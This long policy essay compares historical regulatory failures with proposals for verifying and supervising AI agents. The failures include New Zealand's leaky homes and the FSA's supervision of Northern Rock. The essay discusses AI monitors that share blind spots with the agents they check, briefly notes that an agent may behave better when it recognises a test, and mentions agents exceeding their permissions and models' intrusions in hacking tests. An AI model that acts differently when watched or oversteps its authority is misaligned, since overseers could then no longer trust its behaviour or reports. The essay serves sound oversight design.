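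Peter May's *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003) attributes the crisis largely to weak accountability, because the reform gave builders flexibility without making anyone sufficiently answerable for the results. An inspector in 1998 could not tell whether a wall would still be dry in 2010, so approval depended on judgement and on manufacturers' claims about their products.

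Certifiers had a financial reason to be lenient, because one that failed too many houses risked losing builders to a competitor. But council inspectors, who depended less on builders' business, also passed many leaky homes. An official inquiry in 2002 found failures among designers, builders, manufacturers and inspectors. Ignorance of how the new materials behaved together was probably a large part of the problem. To isolate the effect of capture, a researcher would have to compare leak rates between homes passed by certifiers and homes of the same design and age passed by councils.

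Certifiers also faced the consequences late, if at all. Many had gone out of business by the time owners discovered the rot, and insurers had stopped covering certifiers for leaks. Homeowners and councils paid instead. Similarly, a verifier that approves a claims agent today could close before customers learn that the agent underpaid them.

### Guidance that protects firms

British financial regulators have sometimes let the industry interpret its own duties. In 2006 the FSA considered three ways of recognising guidance written by trade associations, according to Compliance Monitor's *Industry guidance to receive FSA seal of approval*. A "safe harbour" would have required changes to the rulebook. "Implicit recognition" would have had no legal effect. The FSA preferred a "sturdy breakwater", which would bind only the regulator.

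The FCA kept this system of "confirmed" guidance, which gives firms that follow it a defence. Firms may comply in other ways, but the FCA says it can still cite the guidance in an enforcement case as evidence of what a firm should have understood.

An industry that writes lenient guidance could benefit from this protection. If insurers' guidance said that a same-day offer of 70% was normally fair, and the FCA confirmed it, the FCA would have trouble penalising the claims agent for making such offers. The danger is smaller because the FCA reviews guidance before confirming it, the confirmation expires, and it doesn't affect third parties' rights, so a customer could still sue.

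It also helps if the industry is divided. Black reports that the FSA once required representatives of different parts of the industry to agree on guidance about "soft commissions", in which brokers reward fund managers with services such as research. People on opposite sides of a transaction can expose each other's excuses, but insurers writing guidance about their own customers have no such opponents.

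Firms hardly use the system now. Nearly all the documents on the FCA's list have expired, some in 2010, and one that remains in force covers radio advertisements for cars. The FCA's *Enforcement Guide* (2025) still has a section on industry guidance, so firms could still use the system for guidance on AI agents.

### Private regulators for AI

A more ambitious proposal, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), would have governments set the outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one. The regulators would write detailed requirements, monitor their clients and impose penalties. They would compete on cost and efficiency, but would lose their licences if their clients missed the government's outcomes.

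Hadfield and Clark want to attract private money and talent to invent better ways to check AI, which they doubt governments can do. Their proposal would leave the choice of outcomes to elected governments. Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI at the time, and Clark co-founded Anthropic. These industry ties don't make them wrong, and they acknowledge that private regulators might help their clients cheat.

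In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that private regulators in this system are probably no more likely to be captured than public ones, and may be less likely. A private regulator has a reason to please its clients, but it loses its whole market if the government finds that it has failed. It can also afford better experts than an agency whose budget depends on politics. Hadfield compares the system to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under a federal agency's supervision. But that body has no competitors, so it offers little evidence about what happens when firms can choose their regulator.

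Suppose 50 insurers each pay a private regulator £1 million a year, and being lenient would attract ten more. The regulator would earn £60 million a year instead of £50 million. If leniency carries a 5% chance of losing its licence and that year's fees, it would still earn £57 million on average. A regulator that looks only one year ahead will therefore prefer to be lenient unless the chance of losing its licence is above one in six. One that expects to stay in business would also lose its future fees. If it discounts future income by 10% a year, an annual chance of about 2% is enough to keep it strict.

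The threat could therefore work well, but only if the government discovers leniency and is willing to withdraw the licence. Hadfield and Clark imagine perhaps five or ten private regulators in a field. With five of equal size, closing one would leave a fifth of the companies without a regulator, so the government might settle for a warning. Hadfield and Clark also accept that competition may fail if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI.

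They give two examples of governments neglecting this kind of oversight. Before 2008, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) spent far too little on overseeing the checks on Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed twice. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed modeling AI regulation on agencies like the FAA. An AI regulator built on that model should have the FAA's powers but spend enough on overseeing the checks.

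New Zealand's building regime resembled the proposal more closely than either example. The government set outcomes, a national authority approved private certifiers, and the certifiers competed. The authority could withdraw an approval, but that power was of little use while the rot in the buildings was hidden. A regulatory market should therefore start with outcomes that show up within months, such as wrongly refused claims, rather than rare disasters.

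### The American verification laws

Several American states have taken up a milder version of the idea, and California has gone furthest. According to CIO Dive, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026. SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is voluntary, according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. Verifiers must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. A company that expects a bad result can choose not to request an assessment, so the assessments will provide more information about careful companies than careless ones.

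An earlier version of the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write the standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists two seats for AI businesses and one each for academia, civil society, workers, the accountancy board and the attorney general, so the industry could not have outvoted the other members. Under the signed law, the state's Government Operations Agency runs the scheme and convenes working groups instead. Working groups can be more open than a commission, but large companies find it easier to send people to every meeting.

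Technology trade associations opposed SB 813 and AI safety groups supported it, so the bill was hardly an industry proposal. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, sponsored it. In April 2026, Virginia passed a law that only orders a study of the idea (Fathom, 2026). Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme, according to Fathom.

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with support from both parties. It would require independent audits of developers of the most advanced models, and a developer's duties would depend on its size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill grew out of a broader draft,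 the Great American AI Act. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

Anthropic has published its own terms for compulsory evaluation, which the California committee quotes. Evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer, would see its unredacted risk report and publish a review of it, and could disagree with the developer in public. But the developer would still hire the evaluator, and an evaluator that hopes for repeat business has a reason to soften its criticism even if it owns no shares in the developer.

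### Who writes the standards

Companies also have a lot of influence over the standards that verifiers check against. Hadfield and Clark describe how the International Organization for Standardization writes its standards in technical committees. Most of the members are experts employed by companies that will adopt the standards. Consumer groups can join, but few can pay somebody to attend full-time. This matters more for a standard on bias in AI than it did for one on the size of screw threads, because a standard on bias also involves a political judgement about which differences between groups are fair.

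Companies gain even more influence when official standards are late. European standards bodies missed an August 2025 deadline for the standards supporting the AI Act. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that AI providers are meanwhile setting the standards by which regulators will measure them. A provider has to document why its system is accurate enough or has enough human oversight. If no official standard defines "enough", the first court to consider the question may start from the provider's documents.

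Some reliance on the provider is unavoidable, because it knows the system best. But industry members of standards committees also have an incentive to keep specifications loose, as Just Security points out. The best test of whether a committee is captured because it relies on firms' knowledge would be to give it its own engineers and see whether it demands more of the firms.

In June 2026 the heads of several AI companies met the leaders of the G7 countries in France. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer only if governments and civil society take part and the standards are enforceable. Brookings discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors, but its conditions go beyond what the companies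 proposed.

Governments can also intervene in standards bodies directly. Hennessy finds in *European standardization in flux* that the EU has several strong ways to do so, but that using them could damage the legitimacy of European standards. If companies come to see the committees as political, they may stop contributing the expertise that makes the standards useful.

A regulator could have the major AI providers analyse systemic risk on its behalf. If twenty insurers' agents run on one company's model, a fault in that model could make them all underpay claims after the same storm, and the provider may be the only one able to see the pattern. But the danger comes partly from the provider's own market share, and it is unlikely to recommend that half the insurers switch to a competitor. The regulator should collect the provider's data and have someone else analyse it.

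### Which safeguards would have helped

Proposals for independent checking usually combine several safeguards. The three historical cases suggest that each safeguard would have helped in some places but not others.

| Safeguard | London's banks | Minerals Management Service | New Zealand homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator assigns the verifier | Little help, since public supervisors did the checking | Little help, for the same reason | Stops builders from choosing a lenient certifier |
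| Separate funding | Little help, since no single bank decided the FSA's income | Removes the conflict with revenue | Stops certifiers from depending on builders |
| Published findings | Lets outsiders question banks' strategies | Exposes thin inspections | Warns buyers once a type of cladding starts to fail |
| Rights for affected groups | Hard to use, since the eventual victims included all taxpayers | Gives workers and coastal towns a way to object | Helps owners get compensation, but only after the damage |
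| Repeat checks by someone else | Tests whether supervisors missed a risk | Tests inspectors' work | Finds leaks if inspectors return after a few winters |

Having someone other than the firm choose and pay its verifiers would do the most to reduce capture through material interest. The best evidence is *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and remeasured some of the same chimneys. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that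 a plant complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered most. It also dealt with smoke, which a second person can measure with the same instrument. Honest certifiers in New Zealand, even if assigned at random, would not have known from this that the cladding was going to leak. AI verifiers have a similar problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

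How the government pays private regulators also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread, to model a market like the one Hadfield and Clark propose. In the model, paying private regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can backfire. Companies behave well while the regulators are looking hard, so the regulators stop earning bounties and cut their effort, and the companies become reckless again. It worked better to pay the regulators unless they missed unsafe behaviour that they should have found. This is only a model, and the government can withhold the payment only if it has another way to discover what the regulators missed.

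A regulator can test a verifier by rechecking a random sample of the settlements it approved. Suppose 3% of the claims agent's approved settlements should have been rejected. If the regulator rechecks 100 of them, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, provided its own reviewers can recognise mistakes. It should also recheck old cases, because a settlement that looked fair in March may look unfair once the customer has paid the builder.

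Publication helps against all three types of capture because it lets people with other interests and knowledge object. Some recent proposals would require a limited form of it. A late version of California's *SB 813* would require verifiers to report every year to the agency and the legislature. California bills on companion chatbots, which had each passed one chamber by August 2026, would require auditors to send their reports to the attorney general, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Such reports would at least reach someone other than the client, though customers may never see them.

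Capture through a shared outlook is the hardest type to prevent, because no rule about money or contracts affects what officials believe. The FSA was tougher where the affected people could vote and had already complained loudly. A regulator of claims agents could recreate some of that public pressure by giving consumer groups paid experts, access to a sample of settlements, and the right to a written answer when they challenge a verifier's decision.

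## What supervision these standards need

Outcome-based rules need more supervision than prescriptive ones because an inspector who finds an unfamiliar method has to work out whether it achieves the result, rather than just check that a required valve is there. Supervision means that a regulator's staff stay in contact with a firm, gather information about it, judge it and require changes. When the British bank Northern Rock failed in 2007, it had a broad duty to maintain adequate financial resources, but its regulator, the FSA, had hardly checked whether the bank could meet it.

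### Northern Rock

Northern Rock lent people money to buy homes. Savers supplied 63% of its funding at the end of 1997, shortly after it became a bank, but only 22% by the end of 2006. Most of the rest came from financial institutions, which bought bonds backed by its mortgages or lent to it directly, often for less than a year. The bank therefore had to keep finding new lenders, while its own borrowers had decades to repay. In August 2007, losses on American mortgages alarmed investors, and the bank could no longer raise the money it needed.

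Northern Rock's low rate of missed mortgage payments had hidden this weakness, because it was a poor measure of the risk that the bank's own lenders would stop lending. The share of its borrowers who were behind on their payments was less than half the industry average, and its directors expected such good mortgages to remain easy to fund. *Reflections on Northern Rock* (Shin, 2009) blames the bank's high leverage (a lot of borrowing for each pound of shareholders' money) and its reliance on institutional investors, rather than its practice of turning mortgages into bonds.

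On 14 September the bank announced that it would get emergency support from the Bank of England. According to the National Audit Office (2009), savers withdrew just over £4.6 billion in a few days, and on 17 September the Treasury promised to guarantee their deposits. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* called it the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times. The committee mainly blamed the directors for a "reckless business model", but also found that the FSA had "systematically failed in its regulatory duty".

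The FSA's internal auditors reached a similar verdict in March 2008. The FSA's announcement, reprinted in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*, lists four failings. Supervisors didn't press the bank's managers about the danger changing markets posed to its business model. The supervisors' own managers didn't check the quality of the supervisors' work. Too few people supervised the bank, and the FSA didn't fully use the risk information it already had.

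The FSA had intended to keep Northern Rock under "close and continuous" supervision. The auditors counted eight meetings with the bank between January 2005 and 9 August 2007, according to Moore (2008), in *The blame game*. None took place in 2005 and only one in 2006. Five were held on a single day, and two were phone calls. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings each between January and 9 August 2007 alone. Pollock (2008), in *FSA's many failings*, reports that the auditors found agendas for five of Northern Rock's meetings but a typed record of only part of one. They therefore couldn't establish what the supervisors had asked.

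Earlier decisions had made this neglect likely. Until February 2007, the bank was supervised by teams that dealt mainly with insurers. Three heads of department oversaw it in turn, and none met its senior managers, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). In early 2006 the supervisors proposed a formal review every two years, but the FSA settled on every three. It didn't require developed financial analysis in the papers for that decision, so nobody had to compare the bank's funding with its rivals'. The bank's accountants might have raised the subject, but the FSA had no contact with them in 2006, according to Accountancy Age's *No contact between watchdogs and auditors in the year before crisis*.

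Black adds that the FSA as a whole assumed the bank was getting far more attention than it was. The FSA treated the label "close and continuous" as evidence that supervision was taking place. Regulators make the same mistake about firms when they accept a risk plan without asking what the firm has changed.

The FSA's board said that acceptable supervision might not have saved the bank. This conclusion served the board's interests, but it is plausible because few people expected all of the bank's sources of funding to fail at once. The FSA also assumed that the Bank of England would always keep a bank supplied with cash in a crisis. But the bank's published accounts showed its dependence on markets, and a supervisor who compared them with other banks' accounts could have asked it years earlier to hold more cash or arrange emergency credit. The auditors described the case as extreme, so it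 doesn't show how well the FSA supervised banks in general.

### What firms had to show under Treating Customers Fairly

The FSA's Treating Customers Fairly programme used the same eleven Principles, but gave supervisors much more to work with. These were its six outcomes:

- Fair treatment is central to the firm's culture.
- The firm designs products for identified groups of customers and sells them accordingly.
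- Customers get clear information before, during and after the sale.
- Any advice suits the customer's circumstances.
- Products and service are as good as the firm led customers to expect.
- Customers face no unreasonable barriers to switching, claiming or complaining.

Firms had to collect management information (the regular figures managers use to run a business) and use it to show that they were achieving these outcomes. For the last outcome, a firm might report how long claims took and how many customers abandoned them. Mystery shopping supplied some of the information. Black notes that the outcomes also applied to how firms paid commission.

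Northern Rock's supervisors had no equivalent outcome, such as the bank being able to survive three months without new borrowing from the markets. The bank would have reported its cash and the debts falling due each month, and the supervisors could have tested whether it would survive if every lender refused to renew. They could have derived all this from the bank's existing duty to maintain adequate resources.

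The programme's results were less impressive than its design. While it ran, firms still sold payment protection insurance to borrowers who could never have claimed on it. The industry has since paid more than £38 billion in compensation for such policies. Firms had sold many of them before 2006, so this sum doesn't measure how badly the programme failed, but outcomes, data and mystery shopping clearly didn't stop the practice quickly. In 2010 a new government criticised the FSA for paying too little attention to retail customers.

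Mystery shopping should be cheaper for testing AI sales agents than for testing human salespeople. A tester can hold thousands of conversations with an agent for the price of a few branch visits, and can repeat them after every update. The main drawback is that an agent may recognise the tests and behave better in them than with real customers.

### Intensive supervision and trust

After the crisis, the FSA moved to what it called "intensive supervision" of large institutions. Black reports that the FSA increased its supervisory staff by 30%. Its risk division had to approve every supervisory plan, and key internal meetings couldn't go ahead without a member of that division, so a second group of people could notice if a bank was getting eight meetings instead of 43.

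The FSA also began to vet firms' choice of managers more closely. Previously it had mostly checked candidates for criminal convictions, including driving offences. Between October 2008 and January 2010 it interviewed 332 candidates for influential positions and rejected 25. The interviews may also have deterred firms from proposing people they expected to fail. But the figures don't show whether the rejected candidates would have run their firms badly, and more staff and interviews are not in themselves evidence that banks became safer. The FSA closed in 2013, before its new approach had been tested by another crisis.

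Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, explained the change by saying that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". Black concludes that principles-based regulation depends on extensive trust between regulators and firms, and that losing this trust may have been fatal to it. Firms must trust the regulator to apply a broad duty predictably, and the regulator must trust firms to work out honestly what the duty requires.

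A property-based standard for agents requires less trust in managers' character. A supervisor can check an agent's log to see whether the agent exceeded its permissions, but can't replay the conversations in which a bank's directors decided to rely on short-term loans. The supervisor has to trust that the log is complete, but can test that more easily than character, for example by comparing the log with the bank's own record of payments. Operators still need to trust the regulator, because those that expect a fine for every entry will want to record less.

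In *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* (2010), the Canadian legal scholar Cristie Ford argues that principles-based regulation can work under three conditions and that the crisis didn't discredit it as such. The regulator needs enough people, information and expertise to stand up to the industry. It also has to deal with the complexity of what it regulates, which can hide bad outcomes even from competent staff. And people other than regulators and firms must take part, so that the participants don't all come to share the same assumptions.

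Northern Rock's supervision plainly failed the capacity condition. London's banking supervision more generally failed the condition of diverse participants, because regulators, politicians and economists all believed in light-touch regulation. For AI agents, the complexity condition is probably the hardest to meet, because hiring more supervisors doesn't make a model's decisions easier to explain. A standard that names an observable property partly avoids this problem.

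Ford's work on British Columbia also shows that a regulator can change its supervision without changing its rules. According to Black's summary, the province's securities regulator couldn't introduce the principles it wanted, but it still changed how it monitored and enforced its existing rules. A regulator of AI agents could likewise improve its supervision before it gets a new law.

### Norway's offshore regulator

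Norway also uses broad duties offshore. Its Petroleum Safety Authority sets the level of safety companies must achieve, and the companies choose the methods. In January 2019 the country's Auditor General published a review of whether the authority made sure companies corrected the problems it found. The review covered four cases in detail, including the Goliat platform in the Barents Sea and the Mongstad refinery.

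The Auditor General concluded that supervision had a limited effect on safety in these four cases. The authority found breaches and told companies to correct them, but often didn't check that they had. It was also slow to use its stronger powers when companies failed to act. Four cases aren't enough to establish how often this happened across the industry. Supervisors barely visited Northern Rock, whereas Norway's inspectors visited and found the problems but then relied too much on the companies' assurances.

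This reliance would be especially risky with AI agents. An operator may honestly believe that changing an agent's instructions has fixed it, but the agent may then fail in a slightly different situation. Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the company updated its software. A supervisor should therefore repeat the test that exposed the problem, along with new variations, before closing a case.

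### Supervising agents while they act

Suppose a bank offers customers an AI agent that moves their savings to whichever account pays the most interest. An update makes the agent ignore instructions to keep money available, and it starts locking 400 customers a day into fixed-term accounts. If the banking supervisor discovers this at a quarterly meeting, 36,000 people may already be unable to get at their savings. A program that checks every transfer against the customer's instructions and raises an alarm the same day would limit that number to about 400.

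Reed and colleagues argue that reviewing failures afterwards no longer manages risk when agents act autonomously. They want regulation to become active instead of reactive. Actively supervising the savings agents would require live access to their logs and the power to suspend them.

Live access could mean that the supervisor receives a copy of every transfer, or that it has a permanent right to run checks on the bank's system. Running checks on the bank's system is usually better because the supervisor doesn't have to store millions of people's financial records, and the bank can't prepare a special version of the log if it doesn't know which check is coming. Someone still has to confirm regularly that the system records everything.

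The power to suspend has a precedent, since the FCA can already order a firm it authorises to stop an activity, immediately if necessary. But stopping the savings agent completely would also stop useful transfers, and customers who rely on it might miss payments. The supervisor could instead suspend just the agent's permission to open fixed-term accounts. This requires the bank to build the agent so that staff can withdraw each permission separately, and to keep enough staff to take over the work.

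Automatically suspending every agent that triggers an alarm would often be a mistake. Suppose a supervisor monitors 1,000 agents, one of which is seriously misbehaving on a given day, and the monitoring program catches it but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. Automatic suspension would disable about ten harmless agents to stop one harmful one. A person should normally check the alarm first, although an automatic stop makes sense for a few unmistakable events, such as an agent raising its own spending limit.

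Mills proposes an "agentic supervisory model" for the FCA, in which AI would continuously monitor firms and markets, sort the warnings and pass the important ones to staff. Mills argues that AI could make the FCA's routine work faster, help it detect harm earlier, and let it keep up with firms and criminals who use the same technology. Human supervisors would still challenge firms and decide whether to intervene. The FCA's own AI would also have to meet the standards the FCA sets for firms' AI, including that people can explain and audit it.

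The proposal is sensible about who decides, but it depends heavily on firms' data. Mills says firms would have to supply timely, structured, high-quality information. If one bank records a fixed-term deposit as a "transfer" and another as an "investment", the supervisor's program may detect the problem at only one of them. The FCA would therefore have to prescribe a common format for logs, even if it left everything else about the agents to the banks. Its board also has to decide whether to adopt the model.

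### Failures that no single firm can see

Better monitoring of each bank would still miss some of the largest risks. Suppose each of the twenty savings agents has a 1% chance of failing seriously in a given year. If the agents fail independently, the chance that all twenty fail in the same year is effectively zero. If they all run on one developer's model and every failure comes from that model, the chance is 1%. Either way, the expected number of failures is 0.2 a year, and a supervisor who examines one bank at a time will measure a 1% risk at each.

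Mills gives three reasons for such system-wide risks. Many firms rely on the same few models, so they may make similar decisions. Automation lets a problem spread before anyone notices it, and AI's complexity makes it hard to see the risks building up. Mills therefore wants supervisors to map which suppliers firms share, monitor how closely firms' behaviour moves together, and test how their systems respond together under stress.

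Shared behaviour can be dangerous even if no agent malfunctions. Northern Rock's savers had to find out that the bank was in trouble, decide what to do and often queue in the street. A million savings agents could all read the same rumour and withdraw their customers' money within minutes. Each agent would be acting within its authority, and withdrawing might be the right decision for its customer. But together they could bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived. Mills doesn't go this far, but suggests that agents could keep money moving continuously, which might change the prices and products that banks offer.

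A supervisor can look for shared weaknesses by giving the same invented cases to several firms' agents. Suppose it tests two banks' agents on 5,000 cases and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both agents would get about two of the same cases wrong, because 5,000 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 2. If both get the same 60 wrong, they probably have a common weakness. Some cases are hard for any agent, so the supervisor should also test agents that run on other models and see whether the overlap is smaller.

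Once the supervisor finds a shared weakness, it still has to be fixed. One bank can switch to another model, but the danger returns if the other nineteen switch to the same one. The supervisor could limit how much money agents may move out of a bank in an hour, or require banks to have a second model ready. Both measures have drawbacks. A limit on withdrawals, for example, also holds back customers who are right to move their money.

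Mills also recommends a plan for AI incidents that affect many firms, with agreed roles, thresholds for raising the alarm and regular exercises. The authorities had thought about such arrangements for banks in 2007, but the Treasury Committee found that they hadn't prepared adequately to support Northern Rock or planned how to announce a guarantee. An exercise with savings agents could test whether the FCA, the Bank of England and a model's developer can decide within an hour who should act.

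### Reaching the companies that supply the models

If all twenty banks depend on one developer, the supervisor needs information from that developer. In Britain, the most direct way to get it is through the regime for "critical third parties", which the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 created. The Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA can then make rules for those services, demand information, investigate and give the supplier directions.

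This would suit a model whose failure could disable the savings agents at most large banks, but it is less suited to a model that keeps running and makes bad decisions. Steering millions of people into unsuitable accounts isn't obviously a "disruption", and the harm may never threaten the whole financial system. Mills notes that the powers currently cover only systemic issues and suggests that the FCA ask the government to extend them.

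An extension would fill an important gap, because a developer might see from its own tests that an update has made its model more likely to ignore customers' instructions, while the banks would see only scattered mistakes. But designation shouldn't move responsibility away from the banks, which choose what the agent does and which permissions it has. Designation would also be excessive for a small supplier with one or two clients. The supervisor can reach such a supplier by asking the banks to put access rights in their contracts.

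Most of the models that British firms use come from American companies. Mills expects that regulators will need to share information across borders earlier and respond to incidents jointly. A British supervisor can restrict a bank's use of a foreign model within hours, but may wait much longer for the developer's internal test results.

### When supervision is worth its risks

Supervisors who can demand information and order changes have a lot of discretion, and often little oversight. Peter Wills argues in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* that a government should use supervision only when no other form of regulation can achieve the objective, the objective outweighs the risks of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision can achieve it.

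Wills concludes that developers of the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, meet these conditions, and that other forms of regulation can't both allow useful innovation and avoid immense harm. Measurement and fixed rules work badly for disasters that are rare and take unfamiliar forms, so there is a strong case that supervision is necessary. It is less certain that supervision would work, since the FSA had ample powers over Northern Rock and didn't use them.

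The 2026 testing incidents suggest that a capable supervisor could help without understanding the models better than their developer does. Anthropic found its models' intrusions quickly once it checked all its test records instead of a sample. A supervisor could have asked how many records from Anthropic's hacking tests nobody had read.

Most operators of agents don't meet Wills's conditions. A regulator can supervise a shop's refund agent by setting a written limit, occasionally sampling the agent's log and fining the shop for violations. Continuous supervision of every such shop would cost far more than the losses it prevented. The twenty savings agents are a better candidate for continuous supervision because no single operator can see their combined effect on banks, which could be severe.

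People often object to the cost of supervision, even where it is justified. Pollock reports that the FSA department responsible for large banks lost 20 staff over four years of growing workload, partly because managers believed that fewer, better supervisors would be enough. The FSA then planned to recruit 100 more people, who would cost £10 million a year at £100,000 each. The Treasury's guarantee for Northern Rock covered up to £51 billion of liabilities, according to the National Audit Office. The guarantee was not a loss, and better supervision might not have prevented the need for it, but the saving on staff looks small compared with the risk.

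Money won't immediately produce expertise, however, because engineers who understand advanced models can usually earn more at the companies that build them. The FCA can make a firm pay for an outside expert's report, which helps with a single investigation, but it still needs people who can judge the report's quality. The insurance supervisors responsible for Northern Rock probably could have recognised the funding problem if a banking specialist had given them a one-page comparison with its rivals. A regulator with few AI specialists should have them design the tests for all firms and leave routine visits to supervisors who know the business.

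Confidentiality limits what supervisors can collect and share. Logs contain customers' private details, and criminals could learn from a developer's test results how to make its model misbehave. But if a supervisor finds a fault at one bank and keeps it secret, other banks may keep using the same model. The supervisor can usually describe the fault and the fix without naming the bank or publishing the method of attack.

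A more serious objection is that a supervisor with discretion could suspend an agent on weak evidence or quietly let a favoured company continue. The main protection is a written record of what the supervisor saw and decided, and why. Without such a record, the FSA's auditors couldn't reconstruct what its staff had discussed with Northern Rock, and a court or Parliament couldn't have either. After the audit, the FSA set up a group of specialists to review the supervision of all high-impact firms. If the supervisor suspends a company's agent, the company should also be able to appeal quickly, although the suspension may have to continue during the appeal.

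An AI monitor can have the same weaknesses as the agents it monitors. Suppose a savings agent misreads the phrase "I may need this in the spring" and locks up the money. A monitor that runs on the same model may misread it too, and report that the agent followed its instructions. If the monitor normally misses 10% of errors but misses 80% of those caused by a weakness it shares, it will be worst at finding the errors that affect many banks at once.

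A monitor from another developer should help, but there are only a few leading families of models, and they may have learned some of the same mistakes. Simple programs are also useful because they can run some checks without interpreting language, such as flagging every customer who closes a fixed-term account within a month and pays a penalty. The supervisor should also plant known errors among the transfers the monitor checks, as airports do with images of weapons in luggage scanners, and have people read a random sample of the transfers it approved.

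### What a supervisor would need

The four properties that regulators might require of an agent make different demands on its supervisor.

| Property | Data | Access | Test | Skill | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts only within its authority | Written limits and a complete log of actions | Live checks on the operator's system | Compare the log with the limits and with bank records | Data analysis and knowledge of the business | Suspend a permission and order repayment |
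| The operator can stop the agent | Lists of helper agents and queued actions, and results of past drills | A visit or remote session during normal work | Give an unannounced stop order and time the response | Systems engineering | Keep the agent switched off until it passes |
| A reviewer can trace each action to a responsible party | Identities, permissions, model versions and contracts | Records of the operator and its suppliers | Choose 50 actions at random and trace each one | Auditing and contract law | Demand records from suppliers |
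| The agent makes no more errors than a competent human | Cases with agreed answers, and people's results on them | Original case files, including those without complaints | Have reviewers mark human and AI decisions without knowing which is which | Experienced staff and a statistician | Return the task to people and order compensation |

A supervisor could run the checks on authority and stopping for many firms at once. Tracing responsibility takes longer because suppliers may be abroad or refuse to cooperate. The comparison with people is the most expensive.

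The European Commission's AI Office has strong powers over developers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If the documents are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the source code. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers would help trace the supplier's share of responsibility, but they don't let the office monitor a bank's agent in real time.

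The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also worked on research funding, innovation and international policy, and only one of its units specialised in AI safety. That may be enough staff to investigate a few developers. Continuously supervising each leading developer, by reading test records and repeating tests after every new model, would occupy much of such a unit even before it looked at any operators.

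Britain divides the necessary skills and powers differently. Its AI Security Institute, a government research body, had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and tests advanced models, but developers give it access voluntarily. In July 2026 Mills noted that Britain still had no dedicated AI regulator or AI law covering all sectors. The FCA can compel a bank to hand over a savings agent's log and to stop using the agent, but it has fewer people who can test the underlying model. Mills recommends closer ties between the two bodies. For the savings agents, the institute's engineers could design the common test cases, and the FCA could require all twenty banks to run them.
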